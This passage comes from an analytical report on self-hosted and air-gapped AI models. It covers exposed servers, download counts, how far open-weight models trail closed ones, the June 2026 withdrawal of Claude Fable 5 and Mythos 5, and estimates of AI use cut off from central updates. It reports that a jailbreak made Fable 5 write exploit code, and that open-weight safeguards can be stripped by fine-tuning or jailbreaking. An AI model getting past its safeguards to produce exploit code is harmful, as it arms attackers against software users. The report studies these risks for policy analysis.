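The last two rows probably reflect different methods, so the drop of more than half between them may not be a real decline. Germany ranked first in Rapid7's count but a distant third in the Nankai data, behind China and the United States. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys's count of servers exposing any AI-related software, a broader category, rose from 164,088 in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026. Over 110,000 of the servers in the later count were running n8n, a program that automates office tasks and may call a model hosted elsewhere, so the increase is weak evidence of growth in self-hosted models.

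Rapid7 also found signs that strangers had accessed 54.8% of the open servers it examined, such as models the owner had apparently not installed. Lists of models on exposed servers are therefore an imperfect record of what owners choose. The most common model in the Nankai data was a version of SmolLM2 with 135 million weights, which is too small for most serious work but useful for checking that a server responds.

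### Do owners maintain these servers?

Xu and colleagues recorded which version of Ollama each server was running and tracked the servers after five security fixes. For each fix, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses running an older version had upgraded by the end of the study, and another 30% to 65% had disappeared. Even if the highest upgrade and disappearance rates had occurred for the same fix, only about 8% of the servers still visible would have upgraded.

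The server population still became more up to date. The share of servers running a version older than 0.12.4 fell from 61% to 41% in about two months after that version came out, mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones started with recent software. Models on self-hosted machines may be renewed in the same way, where hardly any owners replace their models but new owners start with current ones.

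These figures concern the serving software, and an owner who neglects Ollama could in principle still download a new model. But old software often can't run new designs, so owners who don't update the software tend to be left with older models too. Owners may also not know that they need to update. According to Borecraft, Ollama fixed a flaw in February 2026 without marking the release as a security update, and many operators never realised they should install it.

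The most common version over the year was 0.1.33, from 2024. The obvious explanation is that people abandoned these servers, but some could be decoys. Version 0.1.33 is the last one before the fix for a well-known flaw, so it would be a natural choice for a security researcher trying to attract attackers.

All these surveys can find only machines that the public internet can reach. They miss every air-gapped model and the far more common servers behind company firewalls. Hokkaido University Hospital's Kimi would not appear in any of them. The Nankai scan also covered only Ollama's usual network port, and Censys' *Ollama Drama* found that more than a quarter of exposed instances use a different one. Servers that run vLLM or other programs are missing too.

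The number of exposed servers is therefore a minimum for the number of self-hosted models, which is probably much higher. The upgrade rates are likely too low for self-hosters in general, since people who leave a server open to strangers are probably also careless about updates. Some of the addresses that disappeared may belong to owners who upgraded and added a firewall around the same time.

### Why downloads are not use

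Download counts have the advantage of including owners behind firewalls. Longpre and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, counting each user at most once a day for each model. Even with this limit, models from before 2023 had a surprisingly large share of downloads, because outdated software keeps loading them automatically. For instance, vLLM's test system downloads OPT-125M, a small model from Meta that few people use.

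To remove this noise, they counted only downloads of models less than a year old. That is sensible for measuring which new models are popular, but it also excludes people who deliberately download older ones. The filtered figures therefore can't show how many people do this, and the unfiltered figures greatly overstate the number.

Downloads can also understate use. Lambert and Brand note that a large deployment counts as one download. For example, a bank could download a model once and serve it to 50,000 employees for two years. Many downloads also have nothing to do with chatbots. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a filter for detecting indecent images.

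Lambert and Brand leave out such models and count only those that generate text. In May 2026 the most downloaded model with 7 to 9 billion weights was Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, with 152 million downloads. Llama 2, from 2023, was still in the top ten for that size. Among the largest models, DeepSeek R1 had 25 million downloads and the newer V3.2 had 16 million. These totals are cumulative, so older models have had more time to be downloaded.

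Derivatives, the new models that developers make by training an existing one further, are better evidence than downloads. Downloads can be automatic, but somebody has to train and upload each derivative. In February 2026 about 11% of derivatives on Hugging Face were based on Llama, although Meta had released few new models in the previous year. So a sizeable minority of developers were still choosing old models for new work. By contrast, Llama had dropped out of the monthly top ten on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, by August 2025. The 11% figure doesn't show how many people run these derivatives, or for how long.

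### How current a self-hosted model can be

A self-hoster who installs every release immediately still won't have the best model, because the leading companies don't release their best weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap using a model performance index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, he looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

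On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 now led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

This gap grows daily until a better open model comes out. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The gap was larger when earlier flagship models were released: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek R1. Self-hosters also got Kimi K3.1 Pro later than Moonshot's own customers, who could use it from 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

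The gap is separate from the update lag, which starts at a model's own release. A company that installed Kimi on 4 November had an update lag of only 12 days from the hosted launch, but its new model was about as capable as the best closed model of two months earlier. If the company leaves Kimi in place for a year, both the gap and the lag will grow.

Three months is at the low end of the estimates for general ability. *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an average gap of four months for January to May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers of open models may be tuning them to the public tests, or the test questions may be in the training data. Either way, public scores can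 make an open model look more current than it is.

The gap is also wider in some fields. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly older open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The two groups use different tests, so Barry's higher figure in October doesn't show that the gap had started to widen again.

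The gap could widen if hosted models begin to learn from their users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback, the kind of pooled learning Patel describes. But Moonshot both hosts its models and publishes them, so it could train on its customers' sessions and then release the weights. Self-hosters would benefit from that learning without contributing to it, but only with each new release.

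### Memory and money

Many server owners can't run the leading open-weight models. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). The table shows roughly how much memory several models need to store their weights at four bits per weight. Actual files are somewhat larger, and the chips also need memory for the text they are processing.

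| Model | Weights | Memory at four bits | Hardware that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | an ordinary gaming card |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 35 GB | two 24 GB graphics cards |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | three or more NVIDIA H200 chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | more than one server with eight H200 chips |

An eight-chip H200 server has 1,128 gigabytes of memory. The hospital in Hokkaido runs Kimi K2.6 on one of these servers, so to move to K3 it would have to buy a second server or compress the model more heavily.

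Most very large models use only some of their weights for each token. Longpre and colleagues note that Kimi K2 has a trillion weights but uses 32 billion at a time. This saves a lot of computation but little memory, because the model might need any of its weights for the next token.

The cost also rises steeply with model size, as the estimates for R1 in Chinese hospitals showed. Few hobbyists or small firms could afford a rack of H200s.

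Three measures suggest that most self-hosted models are small. SentinelLABS found that models with 8 to 14 billion weights were the most common on exposed servers, and that 72% of the quantised formats it observed used four bits. About 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* reports that the median open-weight model in research papers has 8 billion. Automatic downloads inflate the second figure, and some of the researchers will have used a hosted copy, but the three measures give similar results despite their different faults.

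Owners of modest hardware can upgrade their models without buying anything, as some hospitals could with V4-Flash. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. If that still holds, someone with one gaming card who installs every suitable release immediately will be up to a year behind the best hosted models. Someone who bought the card in 2024, installed Llama 3 and never replaced the model is much further behind.

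## The June 2026 withdrawal of two Claude models, and copies that cannot be recalled

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and Fable 5's users lost access to it three days later. By contrast, nobody can take away a model that runs on its owner's old gaming card, though that model may date from 2024. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

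At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. From then on, it needed a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

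The shutdown took less than three hours. In Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI says he was using the model at five o'clock and found it offline at eight. OpenAI had needed about a day to roll back GPT-4o. The shutdown also covered the copies of Fable that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered on their clouds, which Anthropic later had to switch back on. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described Fable as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That is probably the number who could have used it, since few can have tried it in three days.

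### Why the models went, and how they came back

The government acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, described this as making a cyber weapon operable and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws. It later found that every older and weaker model it tested could produce the same exploit code.

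Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted Americans to lose access to Fable too, and chose export controls because Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down. Bullock also thinks officials must have known the controls would lead to a shutdown.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a Semafor report that put the number at more than 100. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days, with a new *classifier*, a smaller AI model that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless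 programming requests than before. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Within three weeks, Anthropic used the same servers to give its customers a better model, withdraw it, and return it with a correction. A company with this control can deliver or withdraw an upgrade for all its customers overnight, and a government with authority over the company can force it to withdraw one.

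That authority may outlast the episode. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The administration has not published its framework for advanced models, so outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

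### Did government copies go dark?

Some government users lost access as well. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two anonymous sources. One said some analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) had learned they would lose Mythos. The other thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. Breaking Defense likewise reported that the shutdown probably did not affect Mythos Preview, the version the NSA was using.

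A third account conflicts with this. The Economist's defence editor wrote, citing a US official, that the NSA's red teams, which attack the agency's own networks to find weaknesses, no longer had Mythos. They had been authorised to use it through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Both accounts could be true if other parts of the agency had a separate arrangement.

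None of these reports establishes where the model ran. When the NSA's use of Mythos became public in April, even its purpose was unclear, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If Anthropic hosted the model, it could have closed the accounts. If the NSA had its own copy on a classified network, under terms like those for Claude Gov, Anthropic could not have switched it off, and analysts would have lost access only because their own agency told them to stop using it. The order did not cover the older Claude models on the Pentagon's networks, which the Department was already removing for other reasons.

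### The same order, aimed at a delivered copy

Export law applies most clearly to the weights themselves, which Rozenshtein calls "the cleanest fit" because they are the actual technology. Giving someone the weights probably counts as a release of that technology, but the weights of a hosted model never leave the maker's servers. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this counts as "releasing" the technology. In 2016 the Commerce Department wrote that merely potential access is not a release.

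The Commerce Department had a doubtful legal claim over hosted access, which Anthropic could end in an evening. It would have had a much better claim over a delivery of weights, but only if it acted before the delivery, because Anthropic could not have switched off the delivered copy.

If Commerce had sent Google a similar letter about the air-gapped Gemini it sells to Singapore's government, Google would have had to stop sending new versions and perhaps bring home any staff working at the site. The installed Gemini would have kept answering questions until someone in Singapore turned it off. The site would have been affected gradually, as its model aged and its security patches stopped. Google could presumably shut Gemini down remotely on the connected version of the product.

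An American agency's air-gapped copy is a simpler case, because the government can order its own staff to stop using it. The Pentagon took this approach to removing Claude.

Published weights are even harder to control. Export rules exempt software that is already widely available. A Biden-era rule of January 2025 controlled some closed weights, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that it excluded published ones, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, is more hopeful, but thinks controls work only at the right chokepoints because developers lose control of a model once they publish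 it. For example, a government could make Hugging Face delete a file, which would stop new downloads from that site, but existing copies would keep running.

In the Fable case, Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced the exploit code in Anthropic's tests, and no letter to Anthropic could affect it. It comes from the same Chinese family as the open-weight model at Hokkaido University Hospital. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, told Breaking Defense in June that open-source models would match the new Claude models' abilities within "a few months, at most". His forecast now looks slightly too quick, given Epoch AI's October estimate that open-weight models trail by six or seven months in cybersecurity.

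### Five corrections, and who can make them

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes what a developer can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. The measures fall roughly into five groups: restricting who uses the model, limiting its functions (for example, by turning off its ability to run code), filtering requests and answers, rolling back to an earlier version, and shutting the model down. Anthropic used at least three of these in June 2026. It shut both models down, then restricted Mythos to approved organisations and added a filter to Fable.

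The framework covers models whose developer controls access. It excludes open-source models because most of its restrictions could not be enforced on them. The table extends the framework to the five degrees of separation and shows who can make each correction.

| Correction | Hosted by the maker | Maker-managed on the customer's site | Self-hosted with internet access | Air-gapped, updates carried in | Air-gapped, never updated |
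|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | maker | customer, or maker for the whole site | owner | site staff | owner |
| Limit functions | maker | maker or customer | owner | site staff | owner |
| Filter | maker | maker, by an update | owner, who can also remove the filter | site staff, after someone carries the filter in | nobody, beyond what is already installed |
| Roll back | maker | maker, by an update | owner | site staff, if they kept the old version | nobody, if there is only one version |
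| Shut down | maker | maker or customer | owner | site staff | owner |

Most of the corrections remain possible at every degree of separation, but from the third column onwards the maker cannot carry out any of them itself. It can only publish a warning or offer a better version and hope that operators act on it. Filters are the easiest to lose. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that users of open-weight models can get around the built-in safeguards by further training or jailbreaking, and that nobody can recall the models once they are released. The law firm Paul, Weiss drew a similar lesson from the June withdrawal, warning that action after release will not always succeed, particularly with open-source models.

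A classifier like the one Anthropic added to Fable is a separate program, so a cut-off site could in principle install it without replacing the main model. But the site would have to know it needed one. Claude Gov's monitor cannot block a dangerous prompt, so a jailbreak that worked on the deployed model would keep working until the Department acted.

### Patches and monitoring

The software that runs a model also needs fixing. The Nankai survey found that few owners of exposed Ollama servers install security fixes, and an intruder who exploits an old flaw may be able to read users' prompts or run the model at the owner's expense. An air gap makes a late patch less dangerous because it keeps most intruders out, but it doesn't stop a dishonest employee who is already inside.

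The maker of a cut-off model also cannot see how it is misused. With Fable, Anthropic reviews past activity for patterns of abuse and keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. It also has a programme through which outsiders can report jailbreaks, and a team will watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most serious jailbreaks, it promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the danger. The operators of a cut-off site may eventually hear about a jailbreak found in the hosted model, but if an employee discovers a new one on the site's own copy, Anthropic will probably never know.

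Developers don't see malfunctions either. If DeepSeek's model makes a mistake with drug doses at one hospital, the company learns of it only if the staff report it. Without a report, a nearby hospital running the same model may discover the mistake only when it affects its own patients.

### When the operator does it better

A cut-off model still has an operator, who can read the logs, block a user or shut the model down. At a well-run site, this is a good safeguard. A hospital's IT department knows which doctors should be asking about opioids, whereas a maker that sees only the text of a prompt has to guess. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, partly because it could not tell a defender from an attacker.

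The June order shows the advantage even more clearly. Commerce wanted to exclude foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to cut off everybody because it did not know who its users were. A classified network checks its users' identity and clearance before letting them in, so its operator could probably have carried out the order as written without interrupting Americans' access.

But the reply holds only if the operator is competent and wants to find problems. Most announcements about DeepSeek by leading Chinese hospitals mentioned no prior testing, which gives little confidence in what happened afterwards. Many exposed Ollama servers seem to have no attentive operator. Sometimes the operator is the one misusing the model. Anthropic's restriction on mass surveillance was aimed at the same organisation that would have had to report a breach.

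Being cut off also protects a site from a mistaken withdrawal. Anthropic called the June order a misunderstanding. Customers who had built Fable into their products lost it for 19 days because of a dispute they had no part in, while anyone with their own copy would have kept working.

### Did the withdrawal send customers looking for their own weights?

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists several announcements that promoted independence from American suppliers. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June and promoted it as a model that businesses anywhere could install on their own machines. The city government of Rio de Janeiro released an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen on 14 June. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, advertised Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir urged customers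 to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of this was a coincidence. That is plausible for the wording of the advertisements, but Z.ai and Rio must have been well into building their models before the order, because they cannot have built them in a day or two. In its slogan, Sakana promises freedom from American export law, which a Japanese company could offer on its own servers without giving anyone the weights. Palantir also announced a product, its air-gapped system with NVIDIA, on 30 June, the day Commerce lifted the controls.

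Graylin and Rosenwasser assert that users around the world have lost trust in American AI, but they cite no survey, contract or purchasing figures, and there seems to be no public example of a firm or government that began hosting its own models because of the June order. Such a move would take time, since a bank that decided on it in July might still be choosing servers in December. HSBC made its deal with Mistral six months before the order, and the Chinese hospitals installed DeepSeek more than a year before it, so the withdrawal at most strengthened existing demand.

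## How much AI use is cut off from central updates

Many organisations were using open-weight models before the June withdrawal. Published estimates of these models' share vary from about 9% to 79%, mainly because the publishers count different things, such as money, tokens, developers or companies. None of these figures is the share of AI use that is cut off from central updates, since a company can use an open-weight model that somebody else runs. Nobody seems to have measured that share directly, so any estimate of it has to start from the open-weight figures.

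### Why the published shares run from 9% to 79%

The highest figure comes from SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*. In May 2026, SlashData, a research firm, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. The survey counts a developer who uses an open model for one minor feature the same as one who uses only open models. Only 51% of the open-model users, or about 40% of all the developers surveyed, had an open model in production.

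McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, another joint survey with Mozilla, found that 63% of organisations used an open-source model in early 2025, and again many of them used closed models too.

The lowest estimates are based on spending. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated in the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures' annual report, *2025*, that open-source models held 11% of the American business market for language models, down from 19% a year earlier. They asked 495 decision-makers what share of their AI work ran on each model, then weighted the answers by the size of each company's use to approximate dollars spent. Menlo Ventures (2025) had put the share at 13% in the middle of the year.

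Open-weight models' share of spending understates how much they are used, because they are cheap. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that passes software developers' requests to many AI models. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), open-weight models handled 36% of the gateway's tokens in July 2026 but accounted for only 8.6% of the spending. The 36% is itself a little low, because Vercel counts only models from four Chinese AI developers and leaves out other open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b.

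Open-weight models' share of tokens has also risen very quickly. On Vercel, it was 11% in April. By 22 August it had reached a record 62%, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. It found that the open-weight share there had reached about a third by late 2025. In June 2026 the share was 69%, according to Tunguz, a venture investor.

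| Source | Date | Sample | What the percentage measures | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | July 2026 | its own gateway | spending | 8.6% |
| Tully and colleagues | November 2025 | 495 US business decision-makers | estimated spending | 11% |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | late 2025 | OpenRouter traffic | tokens | about 33% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | its own gateway | tokens | 36% |
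| Constellation Research | 22 August 2026 | Vercel's gateway | tokens | 62% |
| McKinsey | early 2025 | over 700 technology leaders and developers, 41 countries | organisations using at least one open model | 63% |
| Tunguz | June 2026 | OpenRouter traffic | tokens | 69% |
| SlashData | May 2026 | 1,494 developers | developers using at least one open model | 79% |

Gateway traffic is a poor sample of all AI use. People who pay for a gateway want to switch between models and compare prices, so they are more likely than most to try a cheap open model, while people who use ChatGPT directly don't appear in the data. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) puts OpenRouter at only 1–2% of the world's tokens. That figure is second-hand, but Tunguz also writes that open models are still a fraction of overall use. Mozilla reports that open models power roughly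 a third of real-world AI usage, but its analysis used OpenRouter's data, as Carey (2026) explains in *Mozilla Report*, so it is not independent support for the OpenRouter study.

ABI Research's estimate is much higher than the others. It puts open-source models at 35% of global business spending on generative AI in 2025, three times Menlo's figure, and forecasts 55% for 2026. Menlo covers only the United States, which may explain some of the difference. But the 55% forecast looks much too high, because open-weight models account for under 9% of spending even on Vercel's gateway, where they are unusually popular.

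Several of the publishers have money at stake. Menlo invests in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in OpenAI, and two of its staff helped to write the OpenRouter study. The firm also surveyed 100 executives at very large companies. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, report that over a third of those companies now prefer closed models, a share that has grown since 2024. A company that prefers closed models may still use open ones. OpenRouter and Vercel earn money from both kinds, and Mozilla campaigns for open source. These interests favor different results, and they probably explain less of the spread than the choice of what to count.

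Hugging Face (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of its downloads over the past year. Download counts can't show how much AI use is cut off from central updates, because they leave out closed models, which nobody can download.

### Most open-weight tokens run on somebody else's servers

The OpenRouter and Vercel figures cover hosted traffic. Users of these services may choose DeepSeek or Kimi, but a company runs the model for them in its own data centre and can replace or withdraw it. So a rise from 11% to 62% on Vercel's gateway adds almost nothing to the share of AI use that is cut off from central updates.

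The specialised hosts process very large numbers of tokens. Constellation Research reports that Together AI, which runs open-weight models for other companies, handles more than 400 trillion tokens a month, and that its competitor Fireworks handles more than 40 trillion a day. At that rate, Fireworks processes as many tokens in two and a half days as the whole OpenRouter study covered. Activant Capital's *Inference Platforms* (2026) put Fireworks at 13 trillion a day in early 2026, about 30% of Google's volume at the time. Activant is an investor too, and Constellation's later figures come from the hosts themselves.

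Customers of hosted models don't all move to new models at once. They usually choose a version by name, and Wang and colleagues found that many OpenAI customers keep older models because these still "work well enough". Tunguz (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, almost a year old in July 2026, still had 36% as much daily traffic on OpenRouter as Claude Opus 4.8. But changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code, and 81% of its tokens that month ran on models it had not offered six months earlier.

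Fireworks is a less clear case. It says that more than 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data. Fireworks can switch these models off, so the customers using them are not cut off. But a useful upgrade requires someone to repeat the specialised training on a newer base model, as an agency with its own version of Nemotron would have to, so these customers might be slow to benefit from a sudden improvement.

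There seems to be no published figure for the fraction of open-weight use that runs on users' own machines. The exposed Ollama servers suggest that hobbyists add very little to it. If all 23,000 of the persistent servers SentinelLABS found handled 100 tokens a second around the clock, a generous assumption for machines with few users, they would process about 200 billion tokens a day, or 0.5% of Fireworks' volume. Servers behind firewalls are more numerous, but a home computer with one user still adds few tokens.

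The largest unknown is how much AI runs on companies' own servers. Developers told SlashData that their main difficulties with open models were deploying and scaling them, keeping them up to date, and managing the hardware and its cost. A commercial host takes over most of that work. Constellation Research expects businesses to adopt open-weight models faster than self-hosting, and the growth of commercial hosts fits that forecast so far.

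### Surveys of where companies run AI

Surveys of data centres seem to contradict this. In Uptime Institute's *AI Infrastructure Survey*, 46% of organisations that run AI models did most of that work on their own premises. Another 34% mainly used colocation, where a company puts its own machines in a rented building, and only 14% mainly used a public cloud.

Tokens almost certainly don't follow the same pattern, which would put about four-fifths of AI use on private machines. Only 103 organisations answered the question, and Uptime mostly surveys people who operate data centres. A company whose staff use ChatGPT would probably say that it doesn't run AI models. The answers may also include older kinds of AI, such as software that spots faulty parts on a production line, and a small factory's answer counts as much as a global bank's.

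Other surveys confirm that private AI hardware is common but don't measure how much work it does. Deloitte found that 64% of its respondents had begun to deploy "AI factories" on their own premises, at least on a limited scale. Cisco's *The AI Infrastructure Report* (2026) reports that 96% of organisations run AI across a mix of cloud, on-premises and smaller local sites. Cisco sells equipment for such mixtures, and an organisation with a single small server on site would count towards the figure.

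### What the hardware allows

Hardware spending gives a firmer limit. Fernandez (2026), writing for the market research company IDC, reports that cloud and shared facilities accounted for over 86% of spending on AI servers and storage in the third quarter of 2025. Newsbytes.PH's *Global AI infra spending to hit $758B by 2029* puts the previous quarter's share at 84.1%. That leaves about 14% to 16% for hardware that organisations buy for their own use.

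Those private machines probably produce less than 14% of all tokens. A hospital's server is mostly idle at night, while a large host can fill its chips with requests from other time zones. If private hardware processes a third as many tokens per dollar as cloud hardware, which is a guess, a 15% share of spending yields about 6% of tokens. This estimate also assumes that private and cloud operators use the same share of their hardware to run language models.

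Ownership figures are consistent with this. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of the other 29% is not in private server rooms either. According to Epoch's guide to the data, smaller cloud companies are probably the most important owners after the big five. The remainder also includes xAI, Chinese technology companies and national laboratories.

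The hardware figures leave out some self-hosted AI. A company that rents cloud chips and runs its own copy of gpt-oss-120b is self-hosting, but IDC presumably counts the chips as cloud. The figures also leave out gaming cards in home computers. On the other hand, some on-premises systems, such as the connected version of Gemini, are managed by their maker and still receive central updates.

Server sales since then are harder to interpret. Some manufacturers build servers directly for large buyers, mainly the big cloud companies. These manufacturers' share of server revenue fell from 64.1% to 50.2% in the year to early 2026 because established brands won more of the AI business, according to IDC data reported in Cyprus Mail's *AI boom lifts worldwide server revenue to $122.6bn* (2026). *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reports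 that the brands continued to gain in the next quarter. Because brands such as Dell sell to hospitals and banks, their gains may mean that private hardware is growing faster than cloud hardware, but they also sell to the smaller cloud companies.

### A worked estimate

The cut-off share of AI use, measured in tokens, can be estimated by multiplying the open-weight share of all use by the fraction of open-weight use that is self-hosted, then adding the share from closed models that customers run under licence or on classified networks. All self-hosted copies count, however often their owners upgrade them, because the maker can't update them. Multiplying the self-hosted share by the fraction whose owners upgrade less than once a year gives the share that will lag badly.

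| Quantity | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight share of all tokens | 15% | 30% | 50% | guess from spending and gateway data |
| Fraction of this that is self-hosted | 5% | 15% | 40% | guess |
| Self-hosted open-weight use | 0.75% | 4.5% | 20% | product of the two rows above |
| Licensed on-premises and classified use | 0.2% | 1% | 3% | guess |
| **Cut-off share** | **about 1%** | **about 5.5%** | **about 23%** | sum of the two rows above |
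| Fraction of self-hosted use without yearly upgrades | 25% | 40% | 70% | guess |
| **Cut-off share, leaving out self-hosted copies with yearly upgrades** | **about 0.4%** | **about 3%** | **about 17%** | calculated |

The low value for the open-weight share is a little above Menlo's 11%, because cheap models have a larger share of tokens than of dollars. The high value is about the average on Vercel's gateway over the two months to late August. The middle value is below the latest gateway figures because so many people use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude without a gateway.

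The self-hosted fraction has the weakest evidence of any number in the table. The size of Fireworks and Together suggests that it is low. The high value allows for large companies and Chinese institutions that run heavily used private systems without publishing figures.

There is slightly more evidence on upgrades. National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* reports Menlo's finding that 23% of teams had not changed or upgraded their models in the previous year. Many of those teams used hosted models, which are easier to replace, so 25% is a sensible minimum for self-hosters. Owners of exposed Ollama servers hardly ever upgraded their software, which would suggest a figure above 90%, but they are the most careless owners. Most tokens come from busy systems with technical staff, which are probably better maintained. The last row still includes all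 licensed and classified use, because even customers who upgrade often must approve each new version first.

It is unlikely that all the low guesses are right, or that all the high ones are. A cut-off share of 23% would also be hard to reconcile with hardware purchases. Private buyers make only 14% to 16% of those purchases and probably get fewer tokens for their money, so private copies on rented cloud chips would have to supply the rest. A range of 2% to 12% is more believable, with about 5% of tokens as the central guess. The middle case also roughly agrees with the 6% from the hardware calculation, although that calculation includes a guess too.

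The share of AI use cut off from central updates could be twice as high when measured by hardware spending, because private machines sit idle more of the time. It might also be higher when measured by number of users, if many doctors and bank clerks each use a private model for a few short tasks a day.

### The Pentagon as a check

Classified networks can account for only a small part of total AI use. The Pentagon has roughly three million staff, while OpenAI alone serves around one billion people, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Even if all Pentagon staff used only classified models, they would equal about 0.3% of OpenAI's users. If each of them also used ten times as many tokens as an ordinary ChatGPT user, their token use would be about 3% of OpenAI's.

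Both assumptions are far too generous. The two million people who used GenAI.mil in one week of September were on an unclassified network, and the classified networks have fewer users. So the Pentagon's classified use is probably well below 1% of all tokens, unless it runs very large numbers of automated agents on those networks. Other countries' militaries and intelligence agencies add some, but most of the 1% in the middle column has to come from licensed models at companies like HSBC and from air-gapped products like Google's.

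### What would raise the share

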